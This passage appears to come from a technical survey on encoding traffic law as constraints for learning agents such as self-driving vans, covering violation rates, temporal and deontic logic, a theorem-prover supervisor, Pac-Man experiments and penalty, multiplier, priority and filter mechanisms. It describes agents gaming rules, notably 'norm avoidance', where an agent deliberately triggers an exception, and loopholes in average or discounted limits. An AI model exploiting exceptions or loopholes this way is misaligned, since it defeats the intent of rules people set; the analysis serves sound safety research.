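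The psychological model and the weighted average can behave differently when there is a middle option. Suppose a driver can keep to the speed limit, exceed it a little or exceed it a lot. The goal-directed policy gives these options probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average leaves the middle option at 1/3, so it can never be more likely than both of the others. People often prefer a compromise, and the psychological model can reproduce that preference. In 100 simulated grids, the psychological model also reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average, with fewer violations and lower penalties.

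None of these experiments tested human trade-offs, because a program that knew the true penalties produced the demonstrations. Experiments with human decision makers were still only planned in 2021. With a penalty of 50 for entering a forbidden cell and a penalty of 4 for each step, avoiding the cell was better even if it took 12 extra steps, so breaking a rule on purpose would rarely have been the best choice.

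In the emergency example, a single penalty also fails to distinguish speeding to help someone from speeding for profit. A penalty of 50 permits speeding when taking an injured passenger to hospital makes it worth 60, but also when a customer offers a bonus worth 60. Many legal systems excuse some violations in an emergency but not for profit, so the reason for the violation matters as well as the amount at stake. To learn that distinction, an observer needs logs that record the reason.

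### How often drivers break the rules

A designer who wants to copy human trade-offs, or correct for them, needs to know how often people break the rules. Several groups have written traffic rules as conditions a computer can check and counted the violations in recorded traffic.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against German rules for dual carriageways. Bogdoll and colleagues scored drivers in the Waymo Open Motion dataset from six US cities. The most recent figures come from *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from six intersections in four Chinese cities.

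| Rule, as the researchers formalised it | Source | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Three-second gap to the vehicle ahead | Bogdoll and colleagues | Just under half of drivers |
| Speed limit on the lane | Bogdoll and colleagues | Just under 40% |
| Safe stopping distance | Esterle and colleagues | 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | Esterle and colleagues | About one lane change in four |
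| Merging in turn where a lane ends | Esterle and colleagues | About 1% of vehicles in Germany, over 2% in China |
| Not crossing a solid line | Kurenkov and colleagues | 0.04% to 1.8% of road users |
| Not crossing a solid line just before an intersection | *SinD 2.0* | Up to 53% |
| Stopping at a red light (motor vehicles) | *SinD 2.0* | Up to 18% |

The rates depend heavily on how the researchers formalized the rule. The three-second gap commonly recommended in the United States requires 42 metres at 50 km/h. Esterle and colleagues assumed a one-second reaction time, which requires only 14 metres at that speed if both cars can brake equally hard. A driver 20 metres behind the next car would break the first version of the rule but obey the second.

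Bogdoll and colleagues also left out every vehicle slower than 80% of the speed limit, to exclude parked cars and traffic jams. This exclusion raises the share of speeders among the remaining vehicles. Most violations were small, and drivers rarely exceeded the limit by more than about a third.

The high figures in *SinD 2.0* need the most caution. A program generated the labels from the vehicles' paths, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and no large sample has yet been checked by hand. If the map links a lane to the wrong light, hundreds of lawful drivers will appear to run red lights. Still, all four sources provide rough evidence that logs of ordinary traffic include unlawful driving.

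### Does custom interpret the law or break it?

According to Bogdoll and colleagues, people accept slight bending of traffic rules, and a robot that doesn't account for this can disrupt traffic. On this reading, how people drive shows what the law means in practice, and an observer who discards every technical violation loses that information.

The argument is strongest where the written rule is incomplete. German law requires a "sufficient" distance and permits certain manoeuvres in dense traffic, but Esterle and colleagues found no usable number for how dense the traffic must be. The law allows overtaking only at a substantially higher speed, and a court ruling had to set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks. They also found that the rule on merging in turn contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway. Somebody has to fill these gaps before a van can drive itself,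 and the habits of careful drivers are a reasonable source.

Kurenkov and colleagues argue that automated vehicles must follow the rules strictly, because road accidents kill more than 1.19 million people a year and most accidents result from human error. If the legislature set a speed limit because people drove too fast, their speeds can't be evidence of what the limit should mean.

The measured rates give this second reading some support. At one intersection in Chongqing, 53% of motor vehicles crossed the solid line before the stop line, while at another in the same city 24% did. If custom determined what the line means, its meaning would have to differ between the two intersections. Road layout is a more natural explanation. Bogdoll and colleagues also suggest that drivers may keep to speed limits more closely than to safe distances because the penalties for speeding are higher. Obeying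 a rule more closely because the fine is larger is weak evidence of how a driver understands the rule.

Copying a custom can also entrench it. If a fleet of vans uses the bus lane on 5% of trips, the next observer will record those violations too, and human drivers may take them as further evidence that nobody minds.

How far common practice should guide the van depends largely on how the rule is worded. "Sufficient distance" allows a range of defensible values, and custom can help to choose one within it. A red light or a sign closing a lane allows no such range, so frequent violations are evidence about drivers, enforcement or road design, and they don't give the van permission. An exception for emergencies falls in between, because the law may recognise it without listing every case.

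Whichever reading is right, the van still has to account for violation rates, because it shares the road with people who break the law. At the Tianjin intersection in *SinD 2.0*, 42% of non-motorised vehicles ran the red light. A van that models everyone as law-abiding would drive dangerously even if it obeyed the law itself.

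## Turning legal rules into constraints a learner can use

To obey the law even when other drivers don't, a self-driving van needs the rules in a form its planner can check. A closed bus lane is easy to encode because a designer can delete it from the map. A stop sign is harder because the road remains open, and whether the van may cross the line depends on whether it has just stopped.

### From a road sign to a formula

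In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German rules for junctions into formulas. They follow four steps that Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, set out for motorways in 2020:

1. Collect what the law says about the rule, including court decisions and advice from lawyers.
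2. Restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it.
3. Define each term as a test on measured quantities.
4. Join the terms into a logical formula.

At a German stop sign, a driver must stop and give way. The restated rule on stopping, which needs five terms, requires the vehicle to stand still in front of the stop line for a set time before it enters the junction.

| Term | Test |
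|---|---|
| line_ahead | The stop line is in front of the vehicle and less than 1 metre away |
| standing | The speed is at most 0.1 metres per second |
| passes_line | The line is ahead now but not at the next time step |
| stop_sign | The map shows a stop sign for the vehicle's lane |
| traffic_light | A working traffic light controls the junction |

The speed test allows for measurement error, because a sensor rarely reads exactly zero. With shortened names, the formula is

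G[ (passes_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s] (line_ahead ∧ standing) ) ].

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". G means "at every moment from now on", O means "at some moment up to now", and G[0, 3 s] means "throughout the next three seconds". In words, whenever a vehicle passes the line at a stop sign without a working traffic light, it must already have stood just before the line for three seconds.

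The formula is in metric temporal logic, which can express durations such as "for three seconds". Linear temporal logic, which Esterle and colleagues used for German dual carriageways, can express "before" and "until" but is unsuitable for durations. Experts wrote both sets of formulas by hand. *TR2MTL* (2024) proposes using language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

The formula includes details that are not in the law. In the researchers' translation, the sign gives no duration, so they chose the three seconds themselves. They also chose the 1-metre limit. A driver who stops 1.5 metres before the line violates the formula, though probably not the law.

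The formula also assumes that each scenario contains only one junction. Maierhofer and colleagues make this assumption because O covers everything since the start of the recording, so a stop at one junction would also count at the next. On a real trip, a van would have to restart the check at every stop sign.

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false. In recordings from two junctions, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign formula, but most of them never passed a stop sign. To measure how well drivers obey a rule, an observer should count only the occasions when the rule applied.

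### Exceptions and priority

Esterle and colleagues write each rule as a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). They add the negation of any exception to the premise. For example, German law forbids passing on the right, except in dense traffic, on acceleration lanes and lanes that split off, and in built-up areas. The exception for built-up areas doesn't extend to motorways, so the premise must include "(not built-up or motorway)". Without the brackets, the formula would forbid passing on the right on every motorway, even in dense traffic.

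Some exceptions apply only for a limited time. Under the motorway formula for safe distance, a driver may be too close to a car that has just cut in, but must restore the gap within three seconds.

Priority between vehicles also needs encoding. Maierhofer and colleagues assign a vehicle the number 1 at a stop sign, 2 at a give-way sign, 3 where there is no sign, and 4 or 5 on a priority road, depending on the sign and the direction of travel. The vehicle with the higher number goes first.

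Priority between rules is harder to encode. A red light forbids crossing the line, but a German green-arrow sign permits a right turn on red after stopping. The paper's red-light formula excludes vehicles turning right at a green-arrow sign and leaves them to the formula on giving way. The law still requires these drivers to stop before turning, but none of the paper's five formulas does, because the stop-sign formula covers only stop signs at junctions without working traffic lights.

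### What a list of forbidden states leaves out

Methods that infer constraints usually return a list of forbidden states and actions. Legal rules have more structure than such a list, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express that structure. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a notation that puts the condition after a vertical bar.

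- An obligation requires something: O(stop | stop sign). A driver breaks it by leaving something out, so no single position on the road is the violation.
- A prohibition is an obligation not to do something: F(enter bus lane | van) means the same as O(not enter bus lane | van). A list of forbidden states captures this kind of norm directly.
- A permission can override a prohibition: P(enter bus lane | ambulance behind). To reproduce it, a list would have to name every combination of place and circumstance.
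- A constitutive norm says that one thing counts as another: C(pass, overtake). Esterle and colleagues cite German court rulings to this effect. Such a ruling changes the reach of every rule about overtaking at once, whereas a list would need new entries for each rule.
- A contrary-to-duty obligation says what to do after a breach: O(leave at the next exit | in the closed bus lane). A list marks every position in the lane as forbidden, so it doesn't tell a van that is already there what to do.

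Neufeld gives an example of how norms of different kinds can interact: a driver must not proceed at a red light, turning right counts as proceeding, and a driver may turn right at a red light if it is safe. Together, the first two norms forbid the turn, while the third permits it, so a logic that cannot handle exceptions would produce a contradiction.

Defeasible deontic logic resolves the conflict by distinguishing three kinds of rule. A strict rule always holds. A defeasible rule holds unless there is contrary evidence. A defeater can block a conclusion but can't establish one. The designer can also rank conflicting rules. In the example, the ban on proceeding is defeasible and the permission is a defeater. If the only known fact is that the light is red, the logic yields a ban on turning right. If the van then learns that the turn is safe, the defeater blocks that conclusion, whereas in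 classical logic a new fact can never remove a conclusion.

### Rules that depend on the past

Suppose a van stops half a metre before a stop line, then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and crosses the line at about 5 km/h. Another van rolls through without stopping and crosses at the same speed and acceleration. Only the first van acts lawfully, but a reward that depends only on current position, speed and acceleration gives both crossings the same score.

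A reward that depends only on the present state and action is called a Markov reward, and some tasks are beyond any reward of this kind. Suppose a noise bylaw forbids a van from using the same street on its morning and evening rounds, and the choice is between North Street and South Street. The lawful policies are North then South, and South then North. Write r(m, N) for the reward for using North Street in the morning, and the others likewise. Then

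[r(m, N) + r(e, S)] + [r(m, S) + r(e, N)] = [r(m, N) + r(e, N)] + [r(m, S) + r(e, S)].

The left side adds the values of the two lawful policies, and the right side adds those of the two unlawful ones. The sums are equal, so the lawful policies can't both have higher values than both unlawful ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the morning and evening rewards by fixed weights.

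*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that the problem is general. The paper considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. Each can specify tasks that no Markov reward can express. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. The bylaw has the same structure as one of the paper's two counterexamples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates.

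A designer who needs only one lawful plan can still get it from a Markov reward. A reward of 1 for North Street in the morning, 1 for South Street in the evening and 0 otherwise makes a lawful policy the best one. But if roadworks close North Street in the morning, the van has to use South Street then, and it breaks the bylaw in the evening because the reward still favours South Street. This happens because the reward produced lawful behaviour without representing the law. A reward that includes a fine fails in much the same way when the limit changes.

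Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state also records which street the van used in the morning, a reward can penalise using it again. For the stop sign, the state can include a timer that counts how long the van has stood at the line. Crossing with less than three seconds on the timer can then be forbidden like any other action. Esterle and colleagues use a program that converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose current state records as much of the past as the rule needs.

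Adding the timer multiplies the number of states by 31, because with time steps of a tenth of a second it can take any value from 0 to 30 steps. Five independent rules with such timers would multiply the number of states by about 29 million, although a planner can leave out the timers for signs that are far away.

A learner that infers constraints from demonstrations also needs memory. Every lawful driver eventually crosses the stop line, so a learner that records only position and speed will infer that crossing is allowed. If the state also includes the timer, the learner can detect that lawful drivers never cross early.

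Memory doesn't help with the other counterexample, which has two states. The only acceptable policy specifies a certain action in the right-hand state but never reaches that state because of the action it takes in the left-hand one. No reward can favour the correct action in a state the agent never visits. This matters little for punishing violations, since courts mostly judge what drivers did, but it matters more to a licensing authority that wants to know how a van would react to an ambulance it has not yet encountered.

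Logical formulas also have limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one ordering of policies that linear temporal logic and reward machines (rewards with a finite memory) can express but Markov rewards can't, and another that Markov rewards can express but linear temporal logic can't. When neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, a policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so the formula can sort policies into only two groups. That isn't enough for a van that can't avoid breaking some rule and has to choose the least serious violation.

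### A theorem prover as supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a "normative supervisor" in 2021 that applies defeasible deontic logic while an agent acts. Neufeld describes how it works:

1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as "the light is red". It doesn't need to know how the environment will change.
2. A translator adds the norms as logical rules, together with the rule that the agent can take only one action at a time.
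3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden. The time it needs grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

In its original form, the supervisor is a runtime filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If every action is forbidden, it scores each one by how much of the norm system it would violate and allows only the lowest-scoring actions.

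In 2022, Neufeld used the supervisor during training instead. For each action the agent takes, the prover checks whether the rules forbid it. If they do, the agent receives a penalty of −1; otherwise, it receives 0. For each action, the agent learns the expected task reward and the expected total penalty. Neufeld tried two ways of combining them. One adds the penalties, multiplied by a weight, to the task reward. The other considers only the actions with the lowest expected penalty and picks the one with the highest expected task reward.

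Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are the most compliant. If the penalty for each violation is 5 instead of 1, every policy's expected total penalty is five times as large, so the policies' ranking stays the same. The designer therefore doesn't have to tune the penalty, but with the weighted sum must still find a weight large enough to outweigh the task reward. Such a weight exists whenever some policy is as compliant as possible from every state, but its size depends on the task.

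### The Pac-Man experiments

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with 15 cells, one randomly moving ghost and 11 food pellets. Pac-Man gains 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches him. After eating a power pellet, he can eat the ghost for another 200 points.

The norms indirectly forbid eating the blue ghost. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The theorem prover must combine these three norms to derive that a certain move is forbidden. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

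| Use of the norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Runtime filter in test games | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The two ways of combining values produced the same results. The filter alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play, because it kept interrupting a learned strategy that involved eating the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects only at the gate that its route crosses private land and has to turn back. With penalties alone, the agent planned around the ban but still broke it in roughly one game in seven. With both the filter and penalties, it ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it ran into the ghost just as it ate the power pellet.

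When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the agents trained with penalties went back to eating it exactly as often as the agent without norms. The designer changed one rule, and the prover worked out the consequences for every move.

A larger maze with two ghosts was harder. The agent could no longer store a separate value for every state, so it estimated values from a few features. The agent without norms ate 1.67 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 with the filter, 0.034 with penalties and 0.021 with both. Even the filter couldn't prevent every violation, presumably because Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. Putting compliance strictly first also failed in this maze. The agent stayed at its starting point, where it could not break a rule.

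The features also mattered for permissions. Neufeld allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The agent trained with penalties didn't learn the permission, because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. Once it had a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. Similarly, a van whose features don't distinguish ambulances from lorries can't learn an exception for ambulances, however precisely the designer writes it.

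The penalties don't handle contrary-to-duty obligations well. Suppose a van must wait behind a stopped school bus, and if it does pass, it must pass at walking pace. Waiting is obligatory and the van can do only one thing at a time, so the prover forbids both passing slowly and passing at full speed. Each carries a penalty of 1, so the penalties don't favor slowing down if the van is going to pass anyway. Neufeld suggests graded penalties might be better.

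### Arguments and loopholes

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this work. The thesis compares a reinforcement learning agent to Pinocchio, who acts on impulse, and the agent's advisors to Jiminy Cricket, who advises him on right and wrong. These advisors are programs that produce arguments about whether a norm applies, and they represent different stakeholders, who may disagree.

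Each advisor contributes arguments, and one argument can defeat another. For example, "the passenger is badly injured" might defeat the ban on speeding, and "an ambulance has already arrived" might restore it. Writing these arguments by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts them and their relationships from data. A person can inspect the resulting network of arguments to see why the system applied or suspended a norm. Alcaraz tested the agents in simulated taxi environments, recording rewards and violations during training.

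While developing the system, Alcaraz identified a problem called norm avoidance. An agent that learns which circumstances suspend a norm may bring them about on purpose. For example, if a van may enter the bus lane to let an ambulance pass, it could learn to call an ambulance whenever it is late. The van breaks no rule as written, so neither a penalty nor a filter stops it.

Norm avoidance is difficult to distinguish from legitimate use of an exception. Alcaraz's tests vary whether the agent or something else suspended the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal existed, and whether another goal would have led the agent into the same situation anyway. A van that meets an ambulance while delivering to a hospital is a different case from one that called the ambulance. The thesis proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance during training. More precise exceptions alone may not solve the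 problem, since an agent can also learn to meet precise conditions.

### Learning when a norm applies

Designers may know that a norm exists but not when people consider it relevant. For example, a waiter should approach guests who want a drink and stay away from those who don't, but nobody writes down every sign that a guest wants one. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies IRL to demonstrations to learn when people consider a norm relevant.

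One method separates the state, which the agent controls, from the context, which it doesn't. The task and each norm have their own reward function over states. A small neural network, called the activation function, takes the state and the context as input and gives each reward function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent acts on the weighted sum of the reward functions or, in some settings, only on the one with the highest weight. Training adjusts the reward functions and the network together to make the demonstrations as likely as possible.

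Keeping the context out of the state saves a great deal of computation. Ten yes-or-no facts about the surroundings make 1,024 possible contexts. Adding these facts to the state would multiply the computation in each step by about a million, because it grows with the square of the number of states. With separate reward functions, computation grows only in proportion to the number of functions.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks: serving guests at a party, and driving a supply car for a marathon runner who sometimes wants to rest. Running time grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points for three older IRL methods, but linearly for the new one. With five guests, the new method and Bayesian IRL both learned to serve the party. With five supply points, only the new method learned to help the runner when needed and mostly keep away otherwise.

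Several assumptions limit its use for legal rules. The demonstrators all complied with the norms, and computer programs generated their behaviour. The agent must also be unable to influence the context, which rules out the stop-sign timer and the van that calls an ambulance. The scores add up to 1, so activating one norm weakens the others. For example, a higher score for giving way to an ambulance lowers the weight on the speed limit, whether or not the law provides for that.

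*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learns prohibitions as readable rules, from both instructions and examples. When told not to throw away certain objects, the robot looks for a general condition, such as "belongs to someone", that covers the forbidden cases and as few permitted ones as possible. If an instruction is too broad, the robot narrows the rule to fit earlier examples. It may learn, for instance, that "don't touch my things" applies only while the owner is using them.

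The robot also tracks its uncertainty about the facts. If it estimates a 75% chance that a wallet has an owner, the ban on throwing away owned objects applies with a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the ban if this strength exceeds a threshold, which the user has to set because the rule doesn't specify one. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would throw the wallet away.

### Standards without a threshold

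Some legal terms have no agreed test. A driver may have to keep a "sufficient" distance, avoid driving slowly "without good reason", or take "reasonable care". To write these rules as formulas, researchers have to replace such terms with numbers, and different researchers choose very different numbers.

Esterle and colleagues and Maierhofer and colleagues interpret the same sentence of German law differently. At 50 km/h, the former require 14 metres, while the latter's motorway formula requires only 4.6 metres because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. That may be long enough for a computer to react, but hardly for a person.

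Translating the phrase "good reason" into a formula loses even more of its meaning. Under the motorway formula, a car may drive slowly if there is a slow vehicle ahead. Otherwise, on a motorway without a speed limit and with a clear view, it must drive faster than 78 km/h. A damaged tyre is also a good reason to go slower, but the formula doesn't include it.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that precise numbers suit automated vehicles. They say traffic rules are vague because courts must be able to decide cases with incomplete evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records its surroundings and can check a precise rule. This is a good argument for measurable quantities such as distance, but it is weaker for reasonable care, which is vague mainly because nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that matter, even with better sensors.

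Alternatively, a learner can infer a legal standard from court decisions or expert judgements. This is easiest when only one number in the standard is unknown. Suppose courts have held that a gap of 12 metres at 50 km/h was sufficient and one of 8 metres was not. If both cars brake equally hard, the minimum reaction time the gap must allow for is between 0.58 and 0.86 seconds, and each further ruling inside that range narrows it. Because a court says whether the driving was lawful, the learner also avoids a central problem of IRL, which is having to guess whether a driver avoided something out of dislike or obedience.

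Ambiguity returns when several circumstances matter. Suppose a court finds that driving at 30 km/h was careful on a dry, empty street but careless in the rain with children nearby. One learner might conclude that rain requires a lower speed, and another that children do. Both conclusions fit the rulings, but they imply different speed limits near children on a dry day. More rulings help only if some involve rain without children or children without rain, just as more trips helped identify a reward only if they were different enough.

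Court decisions are also an unusual sample of driving. Disputed cases tend to lie near the boundary between careful and careless driving, which makes them informative, like the paths that grazed an obstacle in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. But many reach court only after an accident. If two drivers behave in the same way and only one hits a child, the court records include only that driver's case. A learner may then treat bad luck as carelessness, or miss careless driving that didn't cause an accident.

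Experts can fill some of these gaps. A designer can ask driving instructors about children on a dry day without waiting for an accident. Instructors and courts can also give reasons, and a statement that the children were decisive settles the question that the two rulings left open. But experts may disagree, and someone has to decide whether objections from three instructors out of ten are enough to forbid a manoeuvre. If a learner reduces their answers to a single score, the score hides both the disagreement and how it was resolved.

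A designer can limit the damage by learning only the vague term and writing the rest of the rule by hand. This approach suits the supervisor's logic. Neufeld suggests, as one of possibly many conditions, that moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe. A classifier trained on expert judgements could replace that fixed distance, while the rule that a driver may turn right on red only if it is safe stays as the legislature wrote it. The classifier may still misjudge a gap in traffic when it is raining, but it can't change what the law requires when a turn is unsafe, and lawyers can test the classifier on cases they choose.

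## Enforcing rules on an agent with an unreliable reward

Once a planner can check the rules, the van still has to choose among lawful actions, using a learned reward that may be badly wrong. If the rules are correct and the planner compares only lawful policies, the van stays lawful whatever the reward is. The rules also limit how much a wrong reward can harm the customer.

### What a correct hard rule guarantees

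Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and suppose the two differ by at most ε on every state-action pair that a lawful policy can reach. As before, V(π, r) is the value of policy π under reward r. Let π* be the lawful policy with the highest true value. The van follows π̂, the lawful policy with the highest learned value.

Under any lawful policy, the two rewards differ by at most ε at the first step, which discounting reduces to γε at the next step and γ²ε at the one after. The policy's true and learned values therefore differ by at most

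ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The van's loss against the best lawful policy splits into three parts:

V(π*, r) − V(π̂, r) = [V(π*, r) − V(π*, r̂)] + [V(π*, r̂) − V(π̂, r̂)] + [V(π̂, r̂) − V(π̂, r)].

The outer brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest learned value of all lawful policies. The loss is therefore at most

2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 2. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted total is 10, so the van could lose up to a fifth of it. The loss can reach this limit if, for example, two lawful streets have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 per step but the learned reward is 0.5 for both. A van that chooses the worse street then loses 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

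Forbidden actions don't appear in the derivation, so the bound stays the same even if the learned reward overrates a closed bus lane by 1,000. Under a total ban, the observer learns nothing about the forbidden route's value. This weakness of constrained IRL is harmless while the ban lasts, because the van doesn't need that value.

Enforcing the rules does not correct errors in the learned reward for lawful actions. Suppose vans may use a farm track, but its true reward is −3 per step and no driver in the log used it. If the learned reward for the track is 2 per step and the side street is correctly valued at 1, the van takes the track and loses 4 per step compared with the side street, or 40 over ten steps. A planner tends to select actions with overestimated rewards because it searches for the highest learned reward.

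The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Adding 5 to every reward makes ε equal to 5 and the bound 100, but changes none of the van's decisions.

### A fixed penalty

The bound assumes that the van never breaks the rule, and a designer needs some mechanism to make that true. The simplest one puts a price on violations:

1. Give each violation a cost c of 1.
2. Choose a penalty λ before training.
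3. Find the policy that maximises r̂ − λc.

To choose the penalty λ, the designer must know the most reward the van could gain from a violation. If learned rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward from any point onwards lies between −10 and 10. The van can therefore gain at most 20 from a violation, so a penalty above 20 deters every certain and immediate violation that it can still avoid.

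A delayed violation needs a larger penalty. Suppose that turning into a one-way street forces the van into a closed lane 20 steps later. By then discounting has cut the penalty to 12% of its size, so in the worst case deterring the turn takes a penalty of about 165. A penalty also has less effect when the violation is uncertain. At a penalty of 20, a manoeuvre with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in a violation lowers the expected return by only 0.02, and the van accepts that risk for any larger gain.

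The penalty also fails if the reward falls outside the range the designer assumed, because a large enough bonus for breaking the rule can then outweigh the penalty. The same thing happened when the observer interpreted the rule as a penalty that enough reward could offset.

### A multiplier adjusted during training

Instead of guessing the penalty, the designer can set a limit d on the average cost and let training find the penalty:

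1. Start with some multiplier λ.
2. Improve the policy for the reward r̂ − λc.
3. Measure the policy's average cost C.
4. Replace λ with λ + η(C − d), or with 0 if that is negative, where η is a small step size.
5. Return to step 2.

In theory, replacing the limit with the right multiplier does not change the best value, according to a proof that Liu and colleagues cite.

That result concerns values, though, and the final policy can still be unlawful. Suppose the bus lane is worth 2, the side street is worth 1, and the planner always picks the better option. With λ below 1 it uses the lane on every trip, and with λ above 1 it never does. If the limit d is 0.02, each unlawful round raises λ by 0.98η and each lawful round lowers it by 0.02η, so about one round in 50 is unlawful. The average over training meets the limit, but if training stops when λ is below 1, the van will always use the lane.

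A noisily rational planner avoids these jumps because its choices change gradually with λ. It settles at λ = 4.89, where it takes the lane on 2% of trips.

The designer must measure violations during training, which usually requires letting the agent commit them, at least in a simulator. The guarantee also holds only under training conditions, because the multiplier stops adapting when training ends.

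### Why a limit of 0.02 is not a prohibition

If each unlawful trip counts as 1, a limit of 0.02 permits an average of two unlawful trips in every hundred. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day can therefore break the rule an average of 20 times a day. If violations are independent, a van at this limit has an 87% chance of at least one violation in 100 trips.

The limit on average violations also doesn't restrict where they happen. If a van meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 100, it can illegally pass the bus every time and still average only 0.01 violations per trip.

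Discounting also leaves a gap, because later steps count for less when the limit applies to the discounted share of time, as in an occupancy measure. With γ = 0.9, a van can obey for 38 steps and then drive in the closed lane forever, because all the remaining steps have a combined weight of 0.9³⁸, or about 0.018.

Setting the limit d to zero removes these loopholes in theory, but the update in step 4 can then never lower the multiplier, and a noisily rational planner still occasionally takes the lane at any finite penalty.

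### Strict priority of rules over reward

Strict priority removes the exchange rate between violations and reward:

1. For each action, estimate the lowest expected number of future violations after taking it.
2. Keep only the actions with the lowest estimate.
3. Choose among them by the learned reward.

If its estimates are correct, the van commits as few violations as its situation allows, however large the bonus for committing more. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but the van has to predict violations well into the future, which takes an accurate model of traffic or a lot of training.

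Small differences in the estimates cause problems. If the estimate is 0.0001 violations for leaving the depot and zero for staying, the van stays there forever, much as Neufeld's Pac-Man did in the larger maze. If two lawful routes have estimates of 0.0010 and 0.0011 only because of sampling error, the van takes the route with the lower estimate regardless of the reward.

It helps to add a tolerance, so that the van keeps every action whose violation estimate is within 0.001 of the lowest and chooses among those by reward. But the tolerance applies at every step, so with γ = 0.9 the extra discounted violations can reach 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, which makes the tolerance a small version of the average limit.

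### A runtime filter

A runtime filter leaves the policy as it is and checks each action just before the van carries it out:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts whether the van could still avoid a violation after taking it.
3. If so, the van takes the action.
4. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an allowed action, usually the one closest to the proposal.

The check in step 2 must rule out states from which a violation is unavoidable, as well as forbidden states, so a filter needs the backward reachable tube or a cautious estimate of it. *Control barrier functions* are a common way to provide that estimate. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes such a function as giving each state a number B, which is at least 0 where the system can stay safe. The filter permits only controls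 under which B doesn't fall too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as B approaches zero.

For the van that brakes at up to 7.5 metres per second squared, B can be the distance to the barrier line minus the shortest stopping distance. At 15 metres per second and 20 metres from the line, B is 20 − 15 = 5 metres. Suppose the designer lets B fall by at most its own size each second, which is 5 metres per second here. Without braking, B would fall at 15 metres per second, so the filter makes the van brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder. At 30 metres from the line the filter wouldn't intervene, and at 15 metres it would require full braking.

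If the function is valid and the model of the van is exact, a van that starts with B at 0 or above never crosses the line, however bad its reward is. On ice, with half the braking power, the same filter acts too late. A policy trained without the filter may also perform badly when the filter is applied, as Pac-Man did when only the filter enforced the norms.

The table compares the four mechanisms for a noisily rational planner choosing between the closed bus lane and a side street worth 1. It shows the share of trips in the lane, assuming the van always recognises the lane as closed.

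| Mechanism | Lane's learned reward is 2 | It is 6 from the start | It rises from 2 to 6 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 4 | 5% | 73% | 73% |
| Multiplier, limit of 0.02 | 2% | 2% | 53% |
| Strict priority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runtime filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### When every action breaks a rule

Sometimes the van has no lawful option. If a lorry has broken down in the only open lane and an ambulance is waiting behind the van, the van can only cross a solid line on its left, enter the closed bus lane on its right, or stay put and block the ambulance. The regret bound does not apply in this case, because there is no lawful policy to compare with.

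The four mechanisms handle this situation differently. Suppose the fixed penalties are 1 for crossing the line, 2 for using the bus lane and 10 for blocking the ambulance. The van weighs these penalties against the learned reward, so if that reward overrates the bus lane by more than 1, the van may use the lane instead of crossing the line. With a multiplier whose limit is zero, no policy can reduce the cost to zero in such cases, so the multiplier keeps growing as long as training includes them. It eventually outweighs the reward on ordinary trips too.

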